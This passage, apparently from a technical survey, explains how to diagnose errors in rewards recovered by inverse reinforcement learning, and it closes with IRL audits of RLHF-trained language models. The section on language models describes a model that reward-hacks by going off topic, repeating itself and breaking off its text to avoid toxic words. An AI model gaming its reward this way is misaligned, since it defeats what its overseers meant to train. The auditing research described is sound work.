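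Neither method is worth the extra effort if the modeller already has features that make the reward linear. For rewards that depend on counts or other patterns across many features, a deep Gaussian process is a better choice when demonstrations are scarce, and a neural network is better when they are plentiful.

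## Diagnosing a suspect reward when the true one is unknown

Calculating EVD or the distance between rewards requires the true reward, which is known only in simulations. Someone who has recovered a reward from real behaviour has to look for signs that it is wrong. The six tests below can help, though a reward can pass any one of them and still be wrong. They cover the reward's predictions first, then the inference that produced it, the reward function itself and the algorithm.

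### 1. Compare predicted and observed choices in each context

A model can predict average behaviour correctly and still be wrong in every situation. The observer who records only the driver's speed recovers a weight of −0.30 and predicts that she will drive fast 42.5 per cent of the time everywhere. She actually drives fast 73 per cent of the time on empty roads and 12 per cent near police. Twenty choices in each context would normally reveal the error, because the model predicts 8.5 fast choices in each, with a standard deviation of 2.2, while she makes about 15 on empty roads and 2 near police.

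The pattern of the mismatch also helps identify its cause. If the driver were only less attentive in one context, her log-odds of driving fast would be closer to zero there but would keep their sign. Hers go from 1 to −2, so her preference itself must depend on the context.

An observer who can't detect police can still split the data by things that tend to coincide with police presence, such as the road or the time of day. On the two sets of roads described earlier, the driver goes fast 42.5 and 61 per cent of the time, but a single weight fitted to equal amounts of data from both predicts 52 per cent on each. The gap shows that the fitted reward omits something, but doesn't identify what. At the usual 5 per cent level, about one in 20 splits with no real difference will show a gap by chance, so a surprising gap needs checking on fresh data.

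This test misses every error that doesn't change the predictions, including shaping, redistribution, and a wrong slip probability offset by a wrong penalty. A reward with a separate entry for every state and action will usually pass, because it can be fitted to whatever the demonstrator did.

### 2. Predict behaviour in a changed environment

The observer who thinks the hiker's slip probability is 0.1, when it is really 0.3, recovers a penalty of 30 instead of 10 but still predicts her trips past that pit exactly. If she then walks past another pit, where both know the slip probability is 0.1, the recovered reward predicts that she will take the detour on 88 per cent of trips, but she takes it on 50 per cent.

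The change has to involve the part of the reward that is in doubt. If the reward lost by taking the detour at the original pit is doubled, the right and wrong models both predict 73 per cent, because 0.1 × 30 and 0.3 × 10 are equal. A correct prediction there is no evidence about the penalty. The modeller should first write down the rival explanations, then pick a change for which they predict different behaviour.

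Villin and colleagues' score for choosing environments, described earlier, also bounds the loss from using the current reward in an environment. They prove that, once the method has enough data, this loss is at most the environment's score times a measure of the remaining uncertainty. A high score therefore marks an environment where the reward may be unsafe to use, provided that the features and the demonstrator model are right.

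The demonstrator also has to know about the change. If the hiker believes the new pit is as slippery as the old one, she takes the detour on 88 per cent of trips and the wrong reward passes the test. If she always underestimates the danger by the same factor, the wrong reward passes everywhere, as explained in the section on random dynamics.

### 3. Examine the spread, the restarts and other methods

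A wide posterior means many rewards fit the data. Some of the differences between them may be harmless, so the modeller should compute the best policy for each sampled reward in the environment where the reward will be used. If the policies agree, the spread doesn't matter there. If they disagree, the data aren't enough to determine which policy is best.

Restarting an algorithm that returns a single reward gives similar information. If the runs end with different likelihoods, that suggests the search is getting stuck. Different rewards with the same likelihood suggest that the data can't distinguish them, provided that the rewards still differ under a distance that ignores shaping and scale.

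Raw scores can exaggerate how much recovered rewards disagree. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) recovered rewards from small language models trained to avoid toxic text, keeping the reward from each of 60 passes through the data. Eight of the rewards classified text about equally well, but some gave toxic text large penalties while others gave harmless text large bonuses. Joselowitz and colleagues interpret these as different human preferences. However, adding a constant to every score can turn a penalty for toxic text into a bonus for harmless text without changing which text scores higher, so some of these differences may be meaningless. All 60 rewards also came from successive stages of training, and rewards from independent restarts might have differed more.

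Comparing methods tests only the assumptions on which they differ. GPIRL and BNP-FIRL might agree closely on the driver's reward, but if neither has a feature for police, both will be wrong.

### Why a posterior can be narrow and wrong

With $n$ choices, of which a share $q$ are fast, and a flat prior, the standard deviation of the observer's posterior for the speed weight is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,q(1-q)}}.$$

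After 1,000 choices the standard deviation is 0.064, so the observer is 95 per cent sure that the weight lies between −0.43 and −0.18. The driver's true weight for speed on an empty road is 1, about 20 standard deviations away. Ten thousand choices would shrink the standard deviation to 0.02 without changing the estimate.

Bayes' theorem divides the probability among the rewards that the model allows. If all of them are wrong, the posterior concentrates on the one that fits best, and the width of the posterior doesn't reflect how bad that fit is.

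Fitting each context separately can expose this. The observer's weight is −0.30 on the roads with more police and +0.44 on the others, each with a standard deviation of about 0.06 after 1,000 choices, so no single weight fits both. Splitting the data at random would not help, because each half would contain the same mixture of roads.

### 4. Estimate how rational the demonstrator seems

If the model lacks a feature that matters to the demonstrator, her behaviour will look erratic under even the best weights. Most methods fix $\beta$, the parameter for how reliably she picks better options. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) instead infers $\beta$ along with the weights, and treats a $\beta$ that is low for every set of weights as a warning sign.

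Doubling the weights has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, so the method fixes the length of the weight vector at 1. The driver's full reward has weights of 1 for "fast" and −3 for "fast and police near". Their length is $\sqrt{10}$, so her $\beta$ is 3.2 on this scale. Without the second feature, the best fit is a weight of −1 on "fast" and a $\beta$ of 0.30, which makes her seem about a tenth as rational.

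Twelve people moved a robot arm by hand to carry a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The model had three features: how efficiently the arm moved, how close the cup was to the table, and whether it came too near the laptop.

| Instruction | In the model? | What the method inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights with a high $\beta$, in 10 of 12 demonstrations |
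| Keep the cup away from your body | No | No clear weights, and the lowest values of $\beta$ |
| The same, from another starting position | No | For some demonstrations, a confident but false conclusion that the aim was to avoid the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, right from all 12 together |

Those false conclusions are the most serious failure. From the new starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the wrong feature explained them well. Other paths went near the laptop, and pooling all 12 demonstrations lowered the apparent rationality again. The last row shows the opposite problem, where a good model makes people look irrational. The best path under the model's formula brings the cup down to the table immediately, but most people lowered it gradually.

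Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a low $\beta$ could result from either missing features or a wrong demonstrator model. A useful control is to have the same person demonstrate a goal that the features do cover. If $\beta$ is high for that goal, as it was for avoiding the laptop, missing features are the more likely explanation. Because $\beta$ depends on the units of the features, Bobu and colleagues suggest using a few simulated demonstrations to set the threshold for a low value.

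The test also fails to detect wrong assumptions about the dynamics. The observer who assumes a slip probability of 0.1 fits the hiker's choices perfectly with a penalty three times too large, so on this scale the hiker seems about three times as rational as she is.

The same idea works while a robot is moving. When a person pushes the arm, the robot compares the push with the gentlest one that would have changed the known features by the same amount. A harder push suggests that the person wanted something else, so the robot learns less from it. In a study with another 12 people, this robot ended closer to the intended behaviour when the model lacked the relevant feature, and did no worse when the model had it. Participants also reported having to undo fewer unwanted changes. The experimenters told them what to teach, so the study did not test whether the method works with people's own preferences.

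### 5. Probe the reward function

The modeller can also feed invented inputs to the recovered reward and check whether its outputs make sense. Michaud, Gleave and Russell tried this in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), using a grid game where the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in one of two corners. They trained a neural network to predict the reward from images of the grid before and after each move, and its predictions were nearly always right on ordinary moves.

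A saliency map, which shows how strongly the output depends on each pixel, revealed that the network used almost nothing but the second image. This was suspicious because the agent covers the goal when it arrives, so only the first image shows where the goal was. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned to output 0 whenever a goal was visible and 1 otherwise. They then made up images to test the guess:

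- With the goal deleted, the output was close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing.
- With two goals and the agent on one of them, it was close to 0.
- With many goals, it was negative.

Yet a policy trained on this reward did as well as one trained on the true reward, even in a version of the game with two goals. The learned reward was about 0 on a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, so going to a goal was still best. The learned reward would fail badly in a game with an object that deletes the goals, because the agent would seek that object out.

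In the Atari game Seaquest, the learned reward depended mainly on the score display. Removing the display made the reward much noisier, but a policy trained on it still earned 540 points, against 934 for one trained on the true reward. With the display, the scores were 712 and 1,746, so the learned reward's policy rose from 41% to 58% of the true reward's policy's score when the display was removed. Michaud and colleagues conclude that probes can show what a reward depends on but poorly predict whether it will transfer, and warn that finding no problem may create false confidence.

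Part of the difficulty is that shaping can make a good reward look strange. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, therefore look for the simplest equivalent reward before inspecting it. One version of their method chooses the potential $\Phi$ that minimises the average size of the shaped rewards:

$$\min_\Phi\; \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\bigr|.$$

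The cyclist's shaped reward, from earlier, gives 0 for landing in the ditch and −1.1 for getting home from it, which hides her dislike of falling in. If all five possible steps count equally, the simplest equivalent reward gives +1 for getting home directly by the track, −10 for falling into the ditch, and 0 for everything else, which makes her dislike of the ditch clear. This isn't the original reward, since it gives 0 for getting home by the road, but under both rewards the road is better than the track by 1.2.

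On small grids, the method recovered something close to a simple reward from heavily shaped versions of it. It did not clean up rewards learned by adversarial IRL or from preferences. In a task where a car must climb a hill, the learned rewards stayed noisy after simplification, while shaped versions of the true reward came out clean. Jenner and Gleave infer that the remaining noise was real error. When the true reward is unknown, remaining noise is weaker evidence of error, because a correct reward may have no simple form. One of two equivalent rewards can also be easier to learn from than the other, so the simplified reward may not show what an agent would do in practice.

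A reward can also be made readable by learning it as a decision tree or logical formula from the start, but *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) notes that this can reduce performance. Probing a reward cannot reveal an input that the reward never had. For example, the driver's speed-only reward changes only with speed, as its designer would expect.

### 6. Plant a known reward and reproduce the error

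By this stage the modeller usually has a suspect, and a simulation can test it:

1. Choose a plausible reward, such as a penalty of 10 for falling into the pit.
2. Simulate demonstrations in which the suspected fault is present. Here the real slip probability is 0.3.
3. Run the same algorithm with the same assumptions and amount of data as before. Here it assumes 0.1.
4. Compare the result with the planted reward, then repeat everything without the fault.

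The algorithm recovers a penalty of about 30 with the fault and about 10 without it. If the run without the fault also recovers the wrong reward, the problem is in the algorithm, its settings or the amount of data. This check was needed for BNP-FIRL in Lee and colleagues' comparison.

Reproducing the error shows that the fault could have caused it, but another fault might do the same. Suppose the hiker really slips 10 per cent of the time but believes she slips 30 per cent of the time. She takes the same detours, and an observer who uses the correct 10 per cent again recovers a penalty of 30. But she now falls on 10 per cent of her attempts at the short path, whereas under the first explanation she falls on 30 per cent. The modeller should therefore plant every fault that seems likely and compare all the symptoms, not just the recovered reward.

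### Bounding the loss without the true reward

A posterior also makes it possible to estimate how much a policy might lose. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum draw many rewards $R_i$ from a Bayesian IRL posterior and compute the loss of a chosen policy $\pi$ under each:

$$Z_i = \max_{\pi'} J_{R_i}(\pi') - J_{R_i}(\pi).$$

This is the policy's EVD if $R_i$ is the true reward. They sort the losses and report a high percentile, plus a margin because the sample is finite. With 1,000 samples, the 95 per cent confidence bound on the 95th percentile is the 961st smallest loss. The formula for the margin assumes independent samples, but successive steps of a random walk are not independent, so a careful user would thin the samples or use a smaller sample count in the formula.

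In 200 random grids with planted rewards, the bound was at least as large as the true loss 98 per cent of the time after one demonstration. An earlier theoretical guarantee needed 23,146 demonstrations to give an equally tight bound. In a driving simulation, the bound ranked three policies correctly after a single demonstration of safe driving. It was 0.85 for a policy that avoided other cars, 1.09 for one that ignored them, and 2.44 for one that tried to hit them. A worst-case bound based on feature counts ranked the safe policy last, because that policy kept to the right-hand lane more than the demonstrator had.

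The bound is only as reliable as the posterior. When the demonstrator acted at random 20 per cent of the time, the bound stayed accurate if the algorithm assumed a $\beta$ between about 1 and 10. With a $\beta$ of 50, which treats nearly every action as deliberate, the bound was often below the true loss. Missing features can be worse than a badly chosen $\beta$. After 1,000 choices by the driver, nearly every speed weight in the observer's posterior is negative, so a policy of never driving fast has an estimated loss of zero, although its true loss is 0.5 per choice.

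### Testing a reward with questions

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) asked in *Value Alignment Verification* how few questions a tester needs to check whether an agent's reward leads to behaviour a person would accept. This should be easier than recovering the reward, because the tester only needs a yes-or-no verdict.

Suppose that the tester and the agent use the same features and that the agent is rational. For each state $s$, best action $a$ and worse action $b$ under the tester's reward, the agent's weights $w'$ must satisfy

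$$w'\cdot\bigl(\mu(s,a) - \mu(s,b)\bigr) > 0,$$

where $\mu(s,a)$ is the list of expected feature counts after taking $a$ and then following the tester's best policy. Many of these conditions follow from others, and the test leaves those out. At the cyclist's fork there is only one condition, that the penalty for the ditch is more than 0.4 times the value of getting home. In a larger example, where an agent had to reach a goal on an island without entering the water, two comparisons between routes were enough.

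People usually turn to IRL because they can't write down the true reward, so Brown and colleagues also built tests from a person's preferences between pairs of recorded runs. In a driving simulation with a simulated person, the best tests were always right, and one of them used only six of the 100 preferences collected. In a pilot with real people's preferences, the test was right 72 per cent of the time, which is too low to approve a reward on its own.

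They also prove that testing a rational agent in two specially built environments is enough to verify its behavior, to any chosen tolerance, in every environment with the same states and reward. The theorem doesn't require shared features. However, the tester must know the reward, be able to build any environment, and see the agent's whole policy in both test environments.

The practical tests need the right features. The driver can only answer "it depends" when asked whether she would rather drive fast or slowly. That answer is still useful, because the modeller can then ask what her preference depends on.

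### Recovering rewards from language models

Since 2024, researchers have applied these methods to language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce text that scores highly under a reward fitted to people's preferences. An auditor who sees only the trained model may want to know what its training rewarded.

Joselowitz and colleagues tested whether IRL can recover a known reward from language models, using a classifier that penalises toxic text. They used text from models before and after training as demonstrations. The recovered rewards classified 84 per cent of test sentences correctly for a model with 70 million parameters and 89 per cent for one with 410 million. Adding toxic words to a sentence lowered its recovered reward, and removing them raised it. When the original training had gone badly, the recovered reward hardly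 responded to these changes.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, used a Bayesian version on models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, they compared text $o^+$ from the trained model with text $o^-$ from the original. The reward is linear in features $\phi$ taken from the language model itself, with a Gaussian prior on the weights $\theta$, and the probability of preferring the trained model's text is

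$$P(o^+\succ o^-) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl(-\alpha\,\theta\cdot(\phi(o^+)-\phi(o^-))\bigr)},$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. They split the data into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. The posterior narrowed in every round, which they treat as evidence that the ambiguity was shrinking, and they suggest that a widening posterior would be a sign of conflicting data or a misspecified reward.

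But under this formula every comparison adds curvature to the log-posterior, even if it contradicts the earlier ones, so the posterior narrows each round unless the optimiser fails. The narrowing therefore doesn't show whether the model is right. Bou and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.989 between the uncertainty of a text's reward and the text's distance from the training data. Much of this correlation arises because the reward is linear, so its variance grows with distance from the average text. The uncertainty is a useful warning about unfamiliar text but can't reveal errors on familiar text.

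Their strongest evidence comes from training new models on the recovered rewards. Training on the first round's reward led to reward hacking, where the model raises its score without doing what the reward was supposed to measure. The model avoided toxic words by wandering off topic, repeating itself and breaking off. Training on rewards from later rounds cut toxicity about as much as training on the true reward did. An auditor without the true reward couldn't make that comparison, but could still spot the broken text. On a second task, judging helpfulness, the recovered reward scored the trained model's answer higher only about 73 per cent of the time.

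*IR$^3$* (2026) also uses IRL as an audit after training, then searches the recovered reward for "hacking features" that an auditor could repair. It learns the reward as a separate network, whereas the reward that some training methods already imply is tied to the model's own probabilities and is hard to take apart.

### From symptom to cause

| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
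| Observed choices vary between contexts where the model predicts no difference | A missing feature or combination | Add the context, alone and combined with other features, and predict fresh data |
| The reward fits the old environment but fails in a new one | Wrong dynamics, false beliefs or a missing feature | Measure the dynamics, then watch the demonstrator in a task with a known reward |
| Very different rewards fit equally well | Data that don't determine the reward | Collect demonstrations where the candidates predict different choices |
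| Restarts end with different likelihoods | A search that gets stuck | Plant a reward with no fault and see whether the algorithm finds it |
| Narrow posteriors from different contexts don't overlap | A misspecified model | Plant each suspected fault and compare the patterns |
| The demonstrator seems irrational | Missing features or a wrong demonstrator model | Have the same person demonstrate a goal that the features cover |
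| The reward changes with an input that should not matter | A feature that coincided with a relevant one in the data | Collect data in which the two vary separately |

### Using a reward that is still in doubt

Sometimes several rewards pass every test, and an agent has to act anyway. It can at least avoid treating the recovered reward as valid everywhere. Bobu and colleagues describe inverse reward design, which applies this idea to rewards written by hand. It assumes the written reward leads to roughly the right behaviour in the environments the designer had in mind, and infers a distribution over what the designer really wanted.

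Suppose a designer has in mind roads where police are present half the time, and sets a penalty of 0.5 for driving fast. The penalty could mean that driving fast is always worth −0.5, or that it is worth +1 on empty roads and −2 near police. Both average −0.5 on the roads the designer had in mind, but they differ on an empty road. An agent that keeps both possibilities open can ask the designer before relying on either. The same approach applies to a recovered reward, because it too is evidence about the conditions it came from.

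If the agent can't ask, it can choose a policy that does tolerably well under all the likely rewards. Suppose the hiker's penalty for falling has a 90 per cent chance of being 10 and a 10 per cent chance of being 100. A handrail has cut the probability of slipping to 0.05, and the detour still carries a penalty of 1. The short path's expected penalty is then 0.95, so an agent that plans with the average reward takes it. But if the penalty for falling is 100, the short path's expected penalty is 5, which is 4 worse than the detour. The detour is never more than 0.5 worse than the short path. An agent that minimises the 95th percentile of its loss relative to the better path therefore takes the detour.

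The choice of percentile can change which path the agent takes. At the 90th, the short path's loss is 0, so the agent takes it. A percentile doesn't reflect how bad the losses beyond it are, so Brown and Niekum mention an alternative, conditional value at risk, which averages the losses in the tail. Over the worst 10 per cent of cases, the short path loses 4 on average, and the detour at most 0.5.

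Brown and Niekum demonstrated cautious planning on a small grid of white and red squares. A single training example showed that red was worse than white, but not by how much. The most probable reward made red only slightly worse, so the policy optimized for it sometimes crossed red squares. They then changed the policy one square at a time, always making the change that most reduced the 99th percentile of the loss, and the final policy avoided red.

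Lazzati and Metelli point out that guarding against every reward that fits the data works only if the rewards are bounded, because otherwise every policy has an infinite worst-case loss.

None of these methods makes an agent cautious about possibilities that its posterior leaves out. With the speed-only posterior, the best policy is never to drive fast, whichever percentile the agent uses. A modeller who suspects a fault can add alternatives by hand, for example by giving some weight to a slip probability of 0.3 as well as 0.1, or to a reward that includes police.

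Bobu and colleagues' estimate of $\beta$ falls when the model explains a person's behaviour badly. As $\beta$ approaches zero, every set of weights predicts the behaviour almost equally well, so the robot learns almost nothing from it and keeps its earlier beliefs. They suggest that a robot working alongside someone should then stop and ask for clarification, while one that only receives occasional corrections can ignore those it can't explain and carry on with its task.
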